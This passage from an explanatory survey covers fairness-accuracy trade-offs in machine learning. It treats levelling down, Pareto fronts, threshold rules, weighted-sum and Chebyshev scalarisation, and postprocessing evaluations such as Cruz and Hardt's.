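| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The second model dominates the first on error and demographic parity difference. The two models tie on group errors, so an analyst who compared only those would not notice any change. The loss is visible only if the objectives are the positive decisions that each group receives, and on those the first model dominates. Saini and colleagues write that the outcomes of both groups became strictly worse, but the small group's decisions did not change.

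The philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp are among those who have used levelling down as an argument against egalitarianism, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Applied to classifiers, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a smaller gap is valuable in itself, then a change that only narrows the gap is an improvement in at least one respect.
2. Levelling down narrows the gap.
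3. A change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off is not an improvement in any respect.
4. Therefore, a smaller gap is not valuable in itself.

Liang and colleagues begin with a hospital whose algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of one group and 50% of the other. The hospital could close the gap by misdiagnosing another 40% of the first group, but that seems to benefit no one.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness measures lead to this result in practice. If a measure depends only on how performance is distributed between groups, a developer can satisfy it by lowering the higher figure or raising the lower one. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers adopt it without arguing for it. They point out that it conflicts with the field's presumed aim of improving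 outcomes for disadvantaged groups, and they propose measuring harms instead.

Levelling down has also happened in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery system to show ads for opportunities such as housing more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system did better on the settlement's metrics but raised costs for advertisers, so people saw fewer of these ads. The settlement did not require total views to stay the same.

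An egalitarian can reject the third premise by holding that equality is one value among several, so a change can be better in one respect and worse overall. The hospital's extra misdiagnoses would bring equality, but hardly any egalitarian would think that worth the harm. This reply makes egalitarianism consistent, though it will not convince someone who sees nothing good in the extra misdiagnoses.

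Another reply is that a gap can harm people even if their own error rate stays the same. Job applicants compete for interviews, so if a company wrongly invites many people from group 1, they may take places that suitable people from group 2 would have had. Narrowing the gap then benefits group 2, and the example is no longer pure levelling down. This reply is convincing for interviews and university places, but not for diagnoses, where one patient's correct result takes nothing away from another.

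Some people choose equality even when it leaves everyone worse off. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and colleagues (2007) in which 31% of subjects chose payoffs that were more equal but Pareto-dominated. This is a good reason for a general theory to include such preferences, but it doesn't show that a hospital should act on them.

A compromise is to value equality only once every group meets a minimum standard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a rule that combines egalitarianism with a baseline for each group, and concludes that the baseline makes levelling down the better-off group impossible. The protection depends on where the baseline is set. If the company requires every model's group errors to be no higher than A's, which are 0.18 and 0.10, it excludes both B and D. If it requires only that neither error exceed 0.20, it excludes D but allows B,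 which has a higher error than A in both groups.

The company could also replace the gap with a measure that never rewards levelling down. A Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how the worst-off group fares, and a prioritarian one gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off people. Wilms and Heitz found that the Pareto-optimal rules under egalitarian, Rawlsian and prioritarian measures all set a threshold for each group on people's estimated probability of success.

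### Looking for fairness among efficient models

A common way to train a fairer model is to add a fairness penalty to the training loss. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, show that this can produce models dominated on group errors. They trained logistic regression models on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups, and gradually changed the strength of the penalty. In all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from the Pareto front for group losses, meaning that at least one group could have had better predictions without making the other group's worse.

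Their own method, BADR, works on two levels. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the group losses:

λ₁ × loss in group 1 + λ₂ × loss in group 2

If both weights are positive, no other model can dominate the result, because a dominating model would have a smaller sum. The upper level then adjusts the weights to find the model that does best on a fairness metric the user chooses. The metric therefore only affects which undominated model is selected. This guarantee requires the weights to depend only on the group. Some other reweighting methods, including the one in the six-person example, also use the true outcome to set the weights, so their results may be dominated.

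In tests with seven fairness metrics, BADR did better on the chosen metric than minimax training and other efficient methods, without reducing accuracy on the test data. Its guarantee requires the loss to be strongly convex, which is possible for logistic regression but generally not the case for neural networks.

If inputs are group-skewed, BADR cannot reach the part of the fairness-accuracy frontier where both groups' errors rise and the gap between them shrinks. Choosing BADR therefore rules out levelling down from the start. This suits someone who accepts the levelling-down objection, but an egalitarian who gives the gap enough weight would prefer a model that BADR cannot produce.

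Tanji and colleagues also state that minimax training always gives an undominated model if the group losses are convex. Convexity is not enough, because models can tie. Suppose group 2's loss is the same for every model and is larger than group 1's. Every model then has the same worst loss, so the minimax rule accepts all of them, including those with needlessly high losses for group 1. Strictly convex losses rule this out, and so does the two-step definition of Martinez and colleagues, which removes dominated models first.

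Efficiency in theory does not guarantee good results for each group on new data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. For each method and dataset, the benchmark's selection rule looked first for a model that was better for both groups. If there was none, it looked for one that helped the disadvantaged group at the other's expense, and only then for one that was worse for both. The test results for four of the methods were:

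| Method | Better for both groups | Helped only the disadvantaged group | Worse for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (varies the training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL (learns similar representations across groups) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GapReg (penalises the gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GroupDRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The GapReg result is what we would expect from the levelling-down objection. The GroupDRO result is more surprising, because a minimax method should not harm both groups. But GroupDRO's guarantee applies to the training loss of the best model it could find, whereas these results come from neural networks tested on new images. Across all 13 methods, 39 of the 90 selected models were worse for both groups than the ordinary model, and 29 were better for both. These counts reflect only the direction of each difference, so some differences may be small.

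## What a Pareto front contains and how it is found

A model is Pareto-optimal in a set of models if no other model in the set dominates it. The Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto set, and their objective values form the Pareto front. With error and demographic parity difference as the objectives again, the Pareto set of the company's five models is A, B, C and K, since D is the only dominated model. The Pareto front is

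(0.14, 0.22), (0.17, 0.08), (0.26, 0.02), (0.30, 0)

Two models with the same values are two members of the set but only one point on the front. If the company trained another model with error 0.17 and disparity 0.08, the front would stay the same, although the new model might reject different applicants than B does. Researchers do not use the terms consistently. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, define the front as a set of values, whereas Wilms and Heitz apply "Pareto frontier" to the decision rules.

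A model can be Pareto-optimal in one set of models but not in another. If the company had never trained B, D would be Pareto-optimal, because none of A, C and K dominates it.

*The fairness-accuracy Pareto front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) also defines a weaker property, under which a model is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other model is better on every objective. Suppose the company invited all 1,000 applicants. The selection rates would be equal, so disparity would be 0, and error would be 0.70 because 700 applicants are unsuitable. K dominates this rule because it has the same disparity and an error of only 0.30. But no model can have a disparity below 0, so inviting everyone is still weakly Pareto-optimal. Some search methods guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, so they can return very poor models.

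With three objectives, the front is usually a surface instead of a curve. Liu and Vicente measured error, disparity between the sexes and disparity between races on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They found that reducing one disparity did not require increasing the other, which separate fronts for sex and race could not have shown.

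### Which models the front covers

Papers often refer to "the Pareto front" without naming the set of models behind it. Three sets are common:

| Set of models | What it contains | What its front shows |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Every way of turning the available features into decisions, including random ones | The limit for any method that uses those features |
| One model class | Every model of one type, such as every logistic regression on those features | The limit for that type of model |
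| Trained models | The models that somebody has trained and measured | The best of what is available now |

Enlarging the set of classifiers can improve the front but never worsen it. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses the widest set, in which a classifier may be any measurable function from a person's features and group to a probability of a positive decision. The front for this set still depends on the features, so collecting new features could change it.

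The difference matters in discrimination cases, where Wilms and Heitz note that courts may ask whether an employer could have met its goal with less inequality. The answer is yes if a trained model dominates the employer's model, but if none does, the question remains open because a better model may exist that nobody has trained.

For a model class H, Taufiq and colleagues describe the trade-off by a curve, which gives the least disparity that any model in the class can reach with an accuracy of at least ψ:

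τ(ψ) = min { disparity(h) : h in H, accuracy(h) ≥ ψ }

They set τ(ψ) to 1 if no model is accurate enough. The same formula works for the company's five trained models:

| Accuracy of at least | Models that qualify | Least disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | None | 1 (by convention) |
| 0.85 | A | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | A, B, D | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | A, B, C, D, K | 0 |

For a finite list, the curve is a staircase with one corner at each point of the front. A model above the curve is always dominated. For example, D has an accuracy of 0.81 and a disparity of 0.10, but B is at least as accurate and puts the curve at 0.08. A model on the curve can also be dominated. Inviting everyone has an accuracy of 0.30 and a disparity of 0, which puts it on the curve, but K has the same disparity and is more accurate. To get only Pareto-optimal models from the formula, the company has to break ties in disparity by choosing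 the most accurate model.

Taufiq and colleagues define accuracy and disparity over the whole population, so they can only estimate the curve from a sample, and they put confidence intervals around the estimate.

### Why the best rules are thresholds

Wilms and Heitz determine what the Pareto-optimal rules look like when the set contains all decision rules. Let p be the probability that a person with given features is truly positive. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

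1. The decision and the true outcome each have two possible values.
2. The decision maker benefits from correct decisions. Low error is one such goal, but a company may also count one kind of mistake as worse than the other.
3. The fairness score depends only on one average per group, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate.
4. The rule may treat each group separately.

The conclusion is that every Pareto-optimal rule sets a threshold on p in each group.

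The proof works by exchanging people within a group. Suppose a rule invites an applicant from group 1 with p = 0.5 and rejects another from the same group with p = 0.7. The expected number of mistakes for these two is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. If the company invites the second applicant instead of the first, the expected number falls to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The group's selection rate does not change, so the new rule dominates the old one on error and demographic parity difference. Such an exchange is possible whenever a rule rejects someone with a higher p than someone it invites in the same group, so only threshold rules cannot be improved this way.

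If disparity is the gap in true positive rates, the company must exchange unequal numbers of people to keep the rate constant. It can reject seven applicants with p = 0.5 and invite five with p = 0.7 instead. Each set contains 3.5 suitable people on average, so the true positive rate stays the same, while the expected number of false positives falls from 3.5 to 1.5.

The theorem does not determine where the thresholds should be, and many pairs of thresholds are dominated. For demographic parity, Sakata and Fukuchi give a formula for the optimal pairs. Written in terms of p, it is

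threshold in the favoured group = 1/2 + t / (2 × the group's share of the population)

threshold in the other group = 1/2 − t / (2 × the group's share of the population)

At t = 0, both thresholds are 0.5 and accuracy is at its highest. Increasing t reduces the disparity. The company's groups are equal in size, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. At t = 0.1, they are 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. Rejecting one more applicant from group 1, with p = 0.6, adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 expected mistakes, and inviting one more from group 2, with p = 0.4, adds the same. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, the corresponding decisions would add 0.4 and 0 expected mistakes, so the company could reach the same disparity with fewer mistakes by lowering both thresholds. In a smaller group, one decision changes the selection rate more, so the formula moves that group's threshold further from 0.5.

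### When the best rule prefers less likely successes

A threshold rule normally gives a positive decision to everyone above the threshold. Wilms and Heitz show that a Pareto-optimal rule may instead select only people below an upper threshold. This can happen if a positive decision helps people with a high p and harms people with a low p.

Their example is a treatment that can save patients who have a disease but has severe side effects for those who do not. Treatment is worth +1 to a patient with the disease and −1 to a patient without it. For a patient whose probability of having the disease is p, its average value is therefore p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it. The hospital gains 1 for each correct treatment and loses 0.5 for each unnecessary one.

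Suppose the hospital wants to narrow the gap between two groups' average benefit by reducing the benefit of the better-off group. If it denies treatment to one patient who certainly has the disease, that group's total benefit falls by 1 and the hospital loses 1. If it denies treatment to a patient with p = 0.6, the group's expected total benefit falls by only 0.2 and the hospital loses 0.4. It would have to turn away five such patients to lower the total by 1, and would lose 2. The hospital therefore loses least if it narrows the gap by turning away the patients who are most likely to be ill.

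Wilms and Heitz calculated the front for a simulated population with these values, in which the average p was 0.45 in one group and 0.625 in the other. At gaps above 0.18, the Pareto-optimal rules treated the patients with higher p in both groups, but at gaps below 0.18 they treated the patients with lower p in the group with the higher average. This is an extreme case of levelling down, and few doctors would accept it. These rules are Pareto-optimal only because the objectives are the hospital's gain and the gap, neither of which rules out harming the patients with most to gain.

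Upper thresholds can appear when disparity is the gap in the share of selected people who are truly positive, because a rule can lower that share in one group by selecting people who are less likely to succeed. They do not appear when disparity is the gap in selection rates, because the selection rate counts every positive decision equally.

### What the theorem means for comparing designs

Fairness methods can change the training data, the training process or the decisions of a finished model. The front over all decision rules is the same for all these methods because it depends only on the decision maker's goal, the fairness score and the distribution of p in each group, which is easier to estimate than each individual's p. A researcher can therefore estimate the front once, by trying many pairs of thresholds and discarding the dominated ones, and then measure how far any model is from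 it.

Wilms and Heitz tried this on the Adult dataset. They trained a logistic regression without sex as a feature and tested 10,000 pairs of thresholds for men and women on its predictions. The resulting front clearly dominated the one from Liu and Vicente's method, which changes the training process. Only the threshold rules used sex, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. At the most accurate point of each front, both methods treated men and women alike, and the threshold rule was still more accurate. Liu and Vicente's model had only approximated the sharp threshold at 0.5.

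At a disparity of 0.05, Liu and Vicente's model in effect lowered the threshold for one sex and raised it for the other, even though sex was not among its inputs, presumably because sex could be inferred well enough from other features. Removing the protected attribute may therefore not prevent a model from treating groups differently. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a law that prohibits explicit group thresholds should also consider such a model discriminatory. They describe their observation about the thresholds as anecdotal, since it comes from one method on one dataset.

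Some points on the benchmark front may be out of a company's reach if the law forbids it to use different thresholds for different groups. The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which involves two rates. For equalized odds, the method of Hardt and colleagues sometimes requires choosing at random between two thresholds for the same group.

The theorem also assumes that p is known. In practice, postprocessing sets thresholds on an estimate of p, and a poor estimate gives a poor front. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues (2017) that postprocessing a trained model cannot always reach the best accuracy under equalized odds. Sakata and Fukuchi's method trains a model's internal features so that changing the thresholds later reduces accuracy less. It consistently did better than ordinary postprocessing and was competitive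 with methods that change the training process. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out such an improvement only when thresholds are set on the true p. The next section describes postprocessing experiments by Cruz and Hardt that give evidence about how large the loss is in practice.

### Why weighted sums miss some models

Training with a fairness penalty means minimising error + λ × unfairness, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Wei and Niethammer point out that this is a weighted sum, the simplest form of scalarisation, which turns several objectives into one number. As with the group losses in BADR, no model can dominate the one with the lowest sum. But for some Pareto-optimal models, no choice of weights gives them the lowest sum.

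Suppose the company has only A, C and a new model U, with error 0.22 and disparity 0.10. All three are Pareto-optimal. If w is the weight on error and 1 − w the weight on disparity, their scores are:

| w | A (0.14, 0.22) | C (0.26, 0.02) | U (0.22, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| 0.625 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.175 |
| 0.700 | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.184 |

U never has the lowest score, because it scores lower than A only if w is below 0.60 and lower than C only if w is above about 0.67. As the company raises w, the best model changes directly from C to A at 0.625.

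On a plot, the straight line from A to C passes below U. At an error of 0.22, the line is at a disparity of about 0.087, while U is at 0.10. Every point on the line scores between A and C, so U, which is worse than a point on the line, must score worse than at least one of them. In general, a weighted sum can find only the points on the lower left edge of the front's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around the points. Weighted sums can reach all of a convex front, but on a front with a large dent, they may find only models that strongly favour one objective.

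### Mixing two models at random

The company can reach the line between A and C by using both. For each applicant, it uses A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. The expected error is

1/3 × 0.14 + 2/3 × 0.26 = 0.22

and the disparity is at most

1/3 × 0.22 + 2/3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.087

The mixture's disparity equals this value if A and C favour the same group. If they favour opposite groups, the gaps partly cancel and the disparity is 0.06. Either way, the mixture dominates U because it has the same error and less disparity. Raising A's probability to 0.35 makes the mixture better than U on both measures, with an error of 0.218 and a disparity of at most 0.09.

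U is thus Pareto-optimal among the three trained models but not among all the rules the company could build from them. If the company accepts mixtures, it loses nothing by using weighted sums here, because they yield A and C, which it can mix.

Mixing works this way for error, selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. In Wilms and Heitz's formulas, each of these quantities is a sum of people's probabilities of a positive or negative decision, divided by a number that the rule cannot change, such as the number of suitable applicants. The rate of a mixture is therefore the average of the two models' rates, and its gap is at most the average of their gaps. The same bound holds for the equalized odds difference.

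It is not true of the share of selected people who are truly positive, because the rule also determines how many people are selected. Take two models, X and Y:

| | Selected in group 1 | Of whom suitable | Selected in group 2 | Of whom suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 90 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Y | 20 | 10 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Half X, half Y (on average) | 60 | 50 (83%) | 60 | 34 (57%) |

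With this measure, neither X nor Y has a gap between the groups, but mixing them creates a gap of about 27 percentage points.

Mixing models A and C means deciding some job applications partly by lot, which may not be acceptable. Wei and Niethammer reject completely random classifiers for their "arbitrariness" as well as their low accuracy. A mixture of A and C is less arbitrary, because chance affects only the applicants whom A and C would treat differently. But two applicants with identical records could still receive different decisions, and the company could give the rejected one no reason except the draw. A threshold also separates people who are almost identical, but it treats identical records in the same group alike. The company could avoid treating identical applicants differently by making a single draw for everyone, but it would then be using either A or C, with all of that model's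 error or disparity.

A company that knows p and may set a separate threshold for each group has little need for a lottery, since some pair of thresholds does at least as well as any mixture, by the theorem of Wilms and Heitz. It may still need one when many people share the same p. In the medical example of Liang and colleagues, the only input is a test with two possible results, so any rule between following the test and ignoring it must be random.

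### How Chebyshev scalarisation finds them

If the company rules out random decisions, it needs another way to find models like U. Wei and Niethammer recommend Chebyshev scalarisation, which starts from an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective. For A, C and U, the ideal point is (0.14, 0.02), with A's error and C's disparity. The score of a model is its largest weighted distance from that point:

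max { w × (error − 0.14), (1 − w) × (disparity − 0.02) }

The unweighted distances are 0 and 0.20 for A, 0.12 and 0 for C, and 0.08 and 0.08 for U. With equal weights, U is best because its larger distance is the smallest of the three. U has the lowest score for every w between 0.40 and about 0.71.

The same approach works for any Pareto-optimal model that falls short of the ideal on both objectives. If each weight is 1 divided by the model's distance from the ideal on that objective, both of its weighted distances are 1. A model with a lower score would need both weighted distances to be below 1, so it would have less error and less disparity. It would then dominate the Pareto-optimal model, which is impossible.

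However, Wei and Niethammer caution that the lowest score guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. Suppose the company also had a model with error 0.22 and disparity 0.06. It dominates U, but with equal weights the two have the same score, because only the larger distance counts and both are 0.08 from the ideal error. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step, which breaks such ties by choosing the model with the lowest sum of objectives. The paper uses the method to balance fairness in decisions against fairness in their results, for example in a job training programme that admits two groups equally but helps one more. With the second step, the method finds the whole Pareto set even if the front has dents, provided that it solves each minimisation exactly.

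Training a neural network rarely gives an exact minimum. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, trained otherwise similar networks with weighted sums and with a smoothed Chebyshev score on four fairness datasets. On test data, the weighted sums had the higher average hypervolume, the number that summarises a whole front, on three of the four. On one of those three, COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records, the difference was too small to mean much. Chebyshev scalarisation's better guarantee helps little if the front has no large dents or if training stops far from the minimum.

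The choice of weights also affects how much of the front either method covers. Wei and Niethammer found that evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of similar models, so they spaced theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also rescaled the two objectives before weighting them, trained a network for each weight on several splits of the data, and then removed the dominated networks.

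### Other ways to trace a front

Other methods also produce a list of trained models, from which the researcher removes the dominated ones. Pooling the results of several methods helps because they miss different models.

**Constraints.** The researcher sets a limit on disparity, trains the most accurate model within it, and repeats this with other limits. In principle, this method can find models in dents in the front. With a limit of 0.10, for example, it would choose U from A, C and U. In practice, training may not find the most accurate model within the limit. When Liu and Vicente ran an existing constraint method with evenly spaced limits on disparity in selection rates, 70–80% of the resulting models were dominated. When they measured disparity as a gap in false negative rates, whose formula was not convex, the method produced no reasonable trade-offs. It can also miss part of the front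 if the limits are far apart.

**Multi-gradient descent.** A gradient shows how an objective changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Liu and Vicente combine the gradients of error and disparity into a single step intended to improve both. They start from five random models and take several runs of steps from each, using different random samples of the data. They then remove the dominated results and continue from the rest. On Adult, the method reduced the disparity between men and women almost to zero while lowering accuracy by about 1.5%. It covered the front more evenly than the constraint method, but its models were slightly more likely to be dominated. It can stop at a model that no small change would improve on both objectives, even if a very different model dominates it. Celik and colleagues call a model Pareto stationary if a weighted average of its gradients is zero.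 When the objectives are smooth, every local optimum is Pareto stationary, but so are some models that are not optimal.

Gradient methods have another limitation. Error and disparity jump whenever a single decision changes, so researchers train on smooth substitutes, and a front that looks complete in terms of the substitutes may lack the models with the least actual disparity. Liu and Vicente replaced disparity with the covariance between people's group and their position relative to the decision boundary. On COMPAS, their most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of the white ones. At zero covariance, the figures were 28% and 23%, still 5 percentage points apart.

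**Evolutionary search.** An algorithm such as NSGA-II keeps a population of models, combines and randomly changes them to create new ones, and keeps the best. It ranks undominated models first and, among models of equal rank, prefers those with few close neighbours on the front, which helps to spread the population out. It needs no gradients, so it can use error and disparity directly. However, it has difficulty with models that have many parameters. *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) reports that two related algorithms did not converge to meaningful solutions on its larger networks. On a small test problem, their results were still poor after 100,000 generations. Evolutionary search is more promising when only a few numbers vary, such as group thresholds.

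**Hyperparameter search.** Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of a network. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues varied only these settings in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (2020) and measured the error and disparity of each resulting model. This approach works with any type of model. Random search was surprisingly competitive with five more advanced methods. Their own method saved time by training each model briefly and continuing only with the promising ones, at the risk of discarding models that improve late.

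With disparity limited to 0.1, their best model had an error of 0.159 on Adult, compared with 0.164 for the strongest method designed for fairness. On COMPAS, their best model did worse, with an error of 0.310 compared with 0.285. The search cannot find a combination of error and disparity that no ordinary setting produces, which may explain the COMPAS result. Schmucker and colleagues suggest searching over the settings of fairness methods as well.

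Training a separate model for each point takes a lot of computation, so some researchers train a single network for the whole front, which takes the user's preference as input in the form of weights on the objectives. During training, the network receives random weights and learns to minimise the corresponding score. Afterwards, the user can enter any weights and get a model for them without further training. The network of Navon and colleagues generates all the parameters of a second network, while Taufiq and colleagues feed the weight on disparity into the classifier itself.

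A single network may not have the capacity to do well at every preference. Taufiq and colleagues rely on a guarantee that assumes a large enough network. That assumption is hard to verify, although their curves were consistent with those from separately trained models. Sakata and Fukuchi report that in the original experiments with this technique, the network typically had to be about twice as wide as the separate models to match them. Navon and colleagues note that training can also produce a network whose models are not even locally Pareto-optimal, though they did not find this to be a problem in their tests.

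The front can also collapse, so that different preferences produce nearly the same model. Celik and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, COSMOS, by giving each 25 preferences. On a dataset of face images, COSMOS produced an average of 2 undominated models on the test data, while the two versions of their method produced about 11. On the Adult dataset, the averages were about 17 for COSMOS and 21 to 22 for the new method.

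## Comparing two methods by their fronts

A method that traces a front yields a set of models, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets. Li and colleagues extend dominance from single models to sets S and T in three ways:

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S weakly dominates T | For every model in T, some model in S weakly dominates it | {B} weakly dominates {B, D} |
| S dominates T | For every model in T, some model in S dominates it | {A, B, C} dominates {D} |
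| S is better than T | S weakly dominates T, and S contains a model that nothing in T weakly dominates | {A, B} is better than {B} |

{A, B} does not dominate {B}, because neither A nor B dominates B, but it is still the better set because it contains A as well as B. If S is better than T, anyone who wants less error and less disparity can ignore T, because for every model in T, S has one that is at least as good on both. Adding the dominated model D to {B} makes the set neither better nor worse, because {B} and {B, D} weakly dominate each other.

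The company's method M produced A (error 0.14, disparity 0.22) and C (0.26, 0.02), and method N produced B (0.17, 0.08). No model of either method weakly dominates a model of the other, so the methods are incomparable. Their fronts cross twice:

| Highest error the company accepts | Least disparity with M | Least disparity with N |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.14 to just under 0.17 | 0.22 | No model qualifies |
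| From 0.17 to just under 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.26 or more | 0.02 | 0.08 |

N is ahead in the middle and M is ahead at both ends. If the company can run both methods, it does not have to choose between them, because the pooled set {A, B, C} is better than either method's set alone. The fronts may also cross because the company tried so few settings. N has only one model here, and other settings of N might produce models that dominate A and C.

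### Why averages can rank the wrong method first

Averaging each objective over each front is a simple way to compare two crossing fronts, but it can favor the worse front. B dominates D, so nobody should prefer {D} to {A, B, C}. Yet both fronts have an average error of 0.19, and {D} has the lower average disparity, at 0.10 compared with about 0.107.

Li and colleagues give an example in which averages rank two sets of models wrongly on both objectives. The first set averages 5 on each objective and the second averages 4, where lower is better, yet one model in the first set, B, is better than every model in the second. The averages are misleading because a company will use only one model. Models A and C each raise the first set's average on one objective, but they don't affect a company that picks B.

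Ten of the 95 software engineering studies that Li and colleagues reviewed compared averages in this way. Medians, worst values and significance tests on one objective at a time can also mislead. Comparing the best value on each objective never contradicts dominance, but it ignores the middle of the front. M has the lowest error (0.14) and the lowest disparity (0.02), but these values come from two different models.

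### Is postprocessing enough?

The most ambitious claim of dominance in this field is about postprocessing, which applies group thresholds to a finished model's scores. After Hardt and colleagues proposed it for equalized odds in 2016, hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested these claims with 11,000 trained models and argued that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons.

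A fairness method built on a strong model may beat postprocessing applied to a weak one only because it started from better predictions. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini et al., 2020) compares methods by the accuracy they lose relative to the unconstrained model. This works if all methods start from the same model. Otherwise, a method whose error rises from 0.20 to 0.21 looks better than one whose error rises from 0.14 to 0.17, although the second is still more accurate.

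Researchers usually apply postprocessing so that the equalized odds difference is exactly zero, while most other methods leave some disparity. If a postprocessed model has error 0.20 and disparity 0, and a model from another method has error 0.17 and disparity 0.05, neither model dominates the other. Someone who looks only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second method is better.

To remove the second error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of postprocessing that accepts any limit r on disparity:

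minimise error over the group thresholds, subject to equalized odds difference ≤ r

For each group, the available thresholds give a curve of possible false positive and true positive rates. Random mixtures of thresholds fill in the area under the curve. The method picks one point per group to minimize total error, with no two groups' points differing by more than r on either rate. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. At r = 0, every group must be at the same point, so the method may have to make some random decisions for groups whose outcomes the model predicts well. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, setting r to 0.05 was enough to make randomness unnecessary.

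To remove the first error, they introduced unprocessing, which drops the limit and chooses the group thresholds that minimise error. Unprocessing turns a model trained for fairness into an unconstrained model with the same underlying scores. Suppose it lowers A's error from 0.14 to 0.13 and B's from 0.17 to 0.15. A and B were incomparable, but A's lower error after unprocessing shows that it has the better scores. The company could then postprocess A down to B's level of disparity and expect an error below 0.17.

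Unprocessing hardly changes a model that was trained without a fairness constraint. Such training tends to produce calibrated scores, meaning that in any group, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 minimises error in every group.

The experiment covered 20 combinations of a standard model and a fairness method:

| Fairness method | Combined with | Combinations |
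|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Two methods that change the training data | Each of the four | 8 |
| Exponentiated gradient (constrained training) | Each of the four | 4 |
| Grid search (constrained training) | All except the neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM (constrained training) | Gradient boosting only | 1 |

Five of the six datasets came from the 2018 American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. The sixth was a medical survey of about 49,000 people. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with the two largest, which together with the medical survey made 11 evaluations. In each one, they

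1. trained 50 models per combination with random settings, 1,000 in total;
2. unprocessed all 1,000 on validation data and selected the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness;
3. postprocessed that one model to a series of disparity limits 0.01 apart;
4. compared the resulting front with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In all 11 evaluations, the front from the single most accurate model dominated or matched every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. Some of the other models may have been slightly better, by an amount too small to detect. The result still removes most of the earlier concern that thresholds on imperfect scores give a poor front, because any such loss on these datasets was too small to show up in comparisons with the 19 other combinations.

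Fairness methods can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt reason that such a method made its classifier fairer by finding more accurate scores. They also suggest that the extra computation these methods use may explain why some were more accurate on test data than ordinary gradient boosting. Exponentiated gradient took at least about ten times as long to train as the base model, whereas solving for the postprocessing thresholds usually took a few seconds.

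With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting address changes and employment had a disparity below 0.01 without any fairness constraint. Those two tasks were so easy that they could hardly have shown a difference between methods. The four-group income task was much harder, since its most accurate model had a disparity of 0.38.

A proof by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing it is close to optimal for equalized odds, and gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables of census data. The shortfall that Woodworth and colleagues proved possible did not appear among the 11,000 models. Scores may be further from the true probabilities on small datasets, and the medical survey's confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate loss.

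Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, equalized odds and methods with usable open-source code. Their conclusion also assumes that the company knows each person's group and may lawfully use it when making decisions. Postprocessing an accurate model is still a baseline that any new method should have to beat, and some may do so. Sakata and Fukuchi's method did better than ordinary postprocessing in their own tests.

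### Images and vision-language models

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* examined a similar question about images in 2026. Searching for the best settings for each method on each dataset took more than 10,000 A100 GPU hours. Most methods did not significantly outperform the carefully tuned ordinary model.

The optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected both accuracy and disparity, while network depth and batch size mattered less. A researcher who tunes a new method but not the baseline can therefore find an improvement that comes only from the tuning. For image models, this is similar to the problem of comparing methods that use different base models.

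Selecting models on validation data also made some methods look better than they were. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network, was better than the ordinary model for both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but on only two in testing. RandAugment was also better on all seven in validation, and it remained better in testing.

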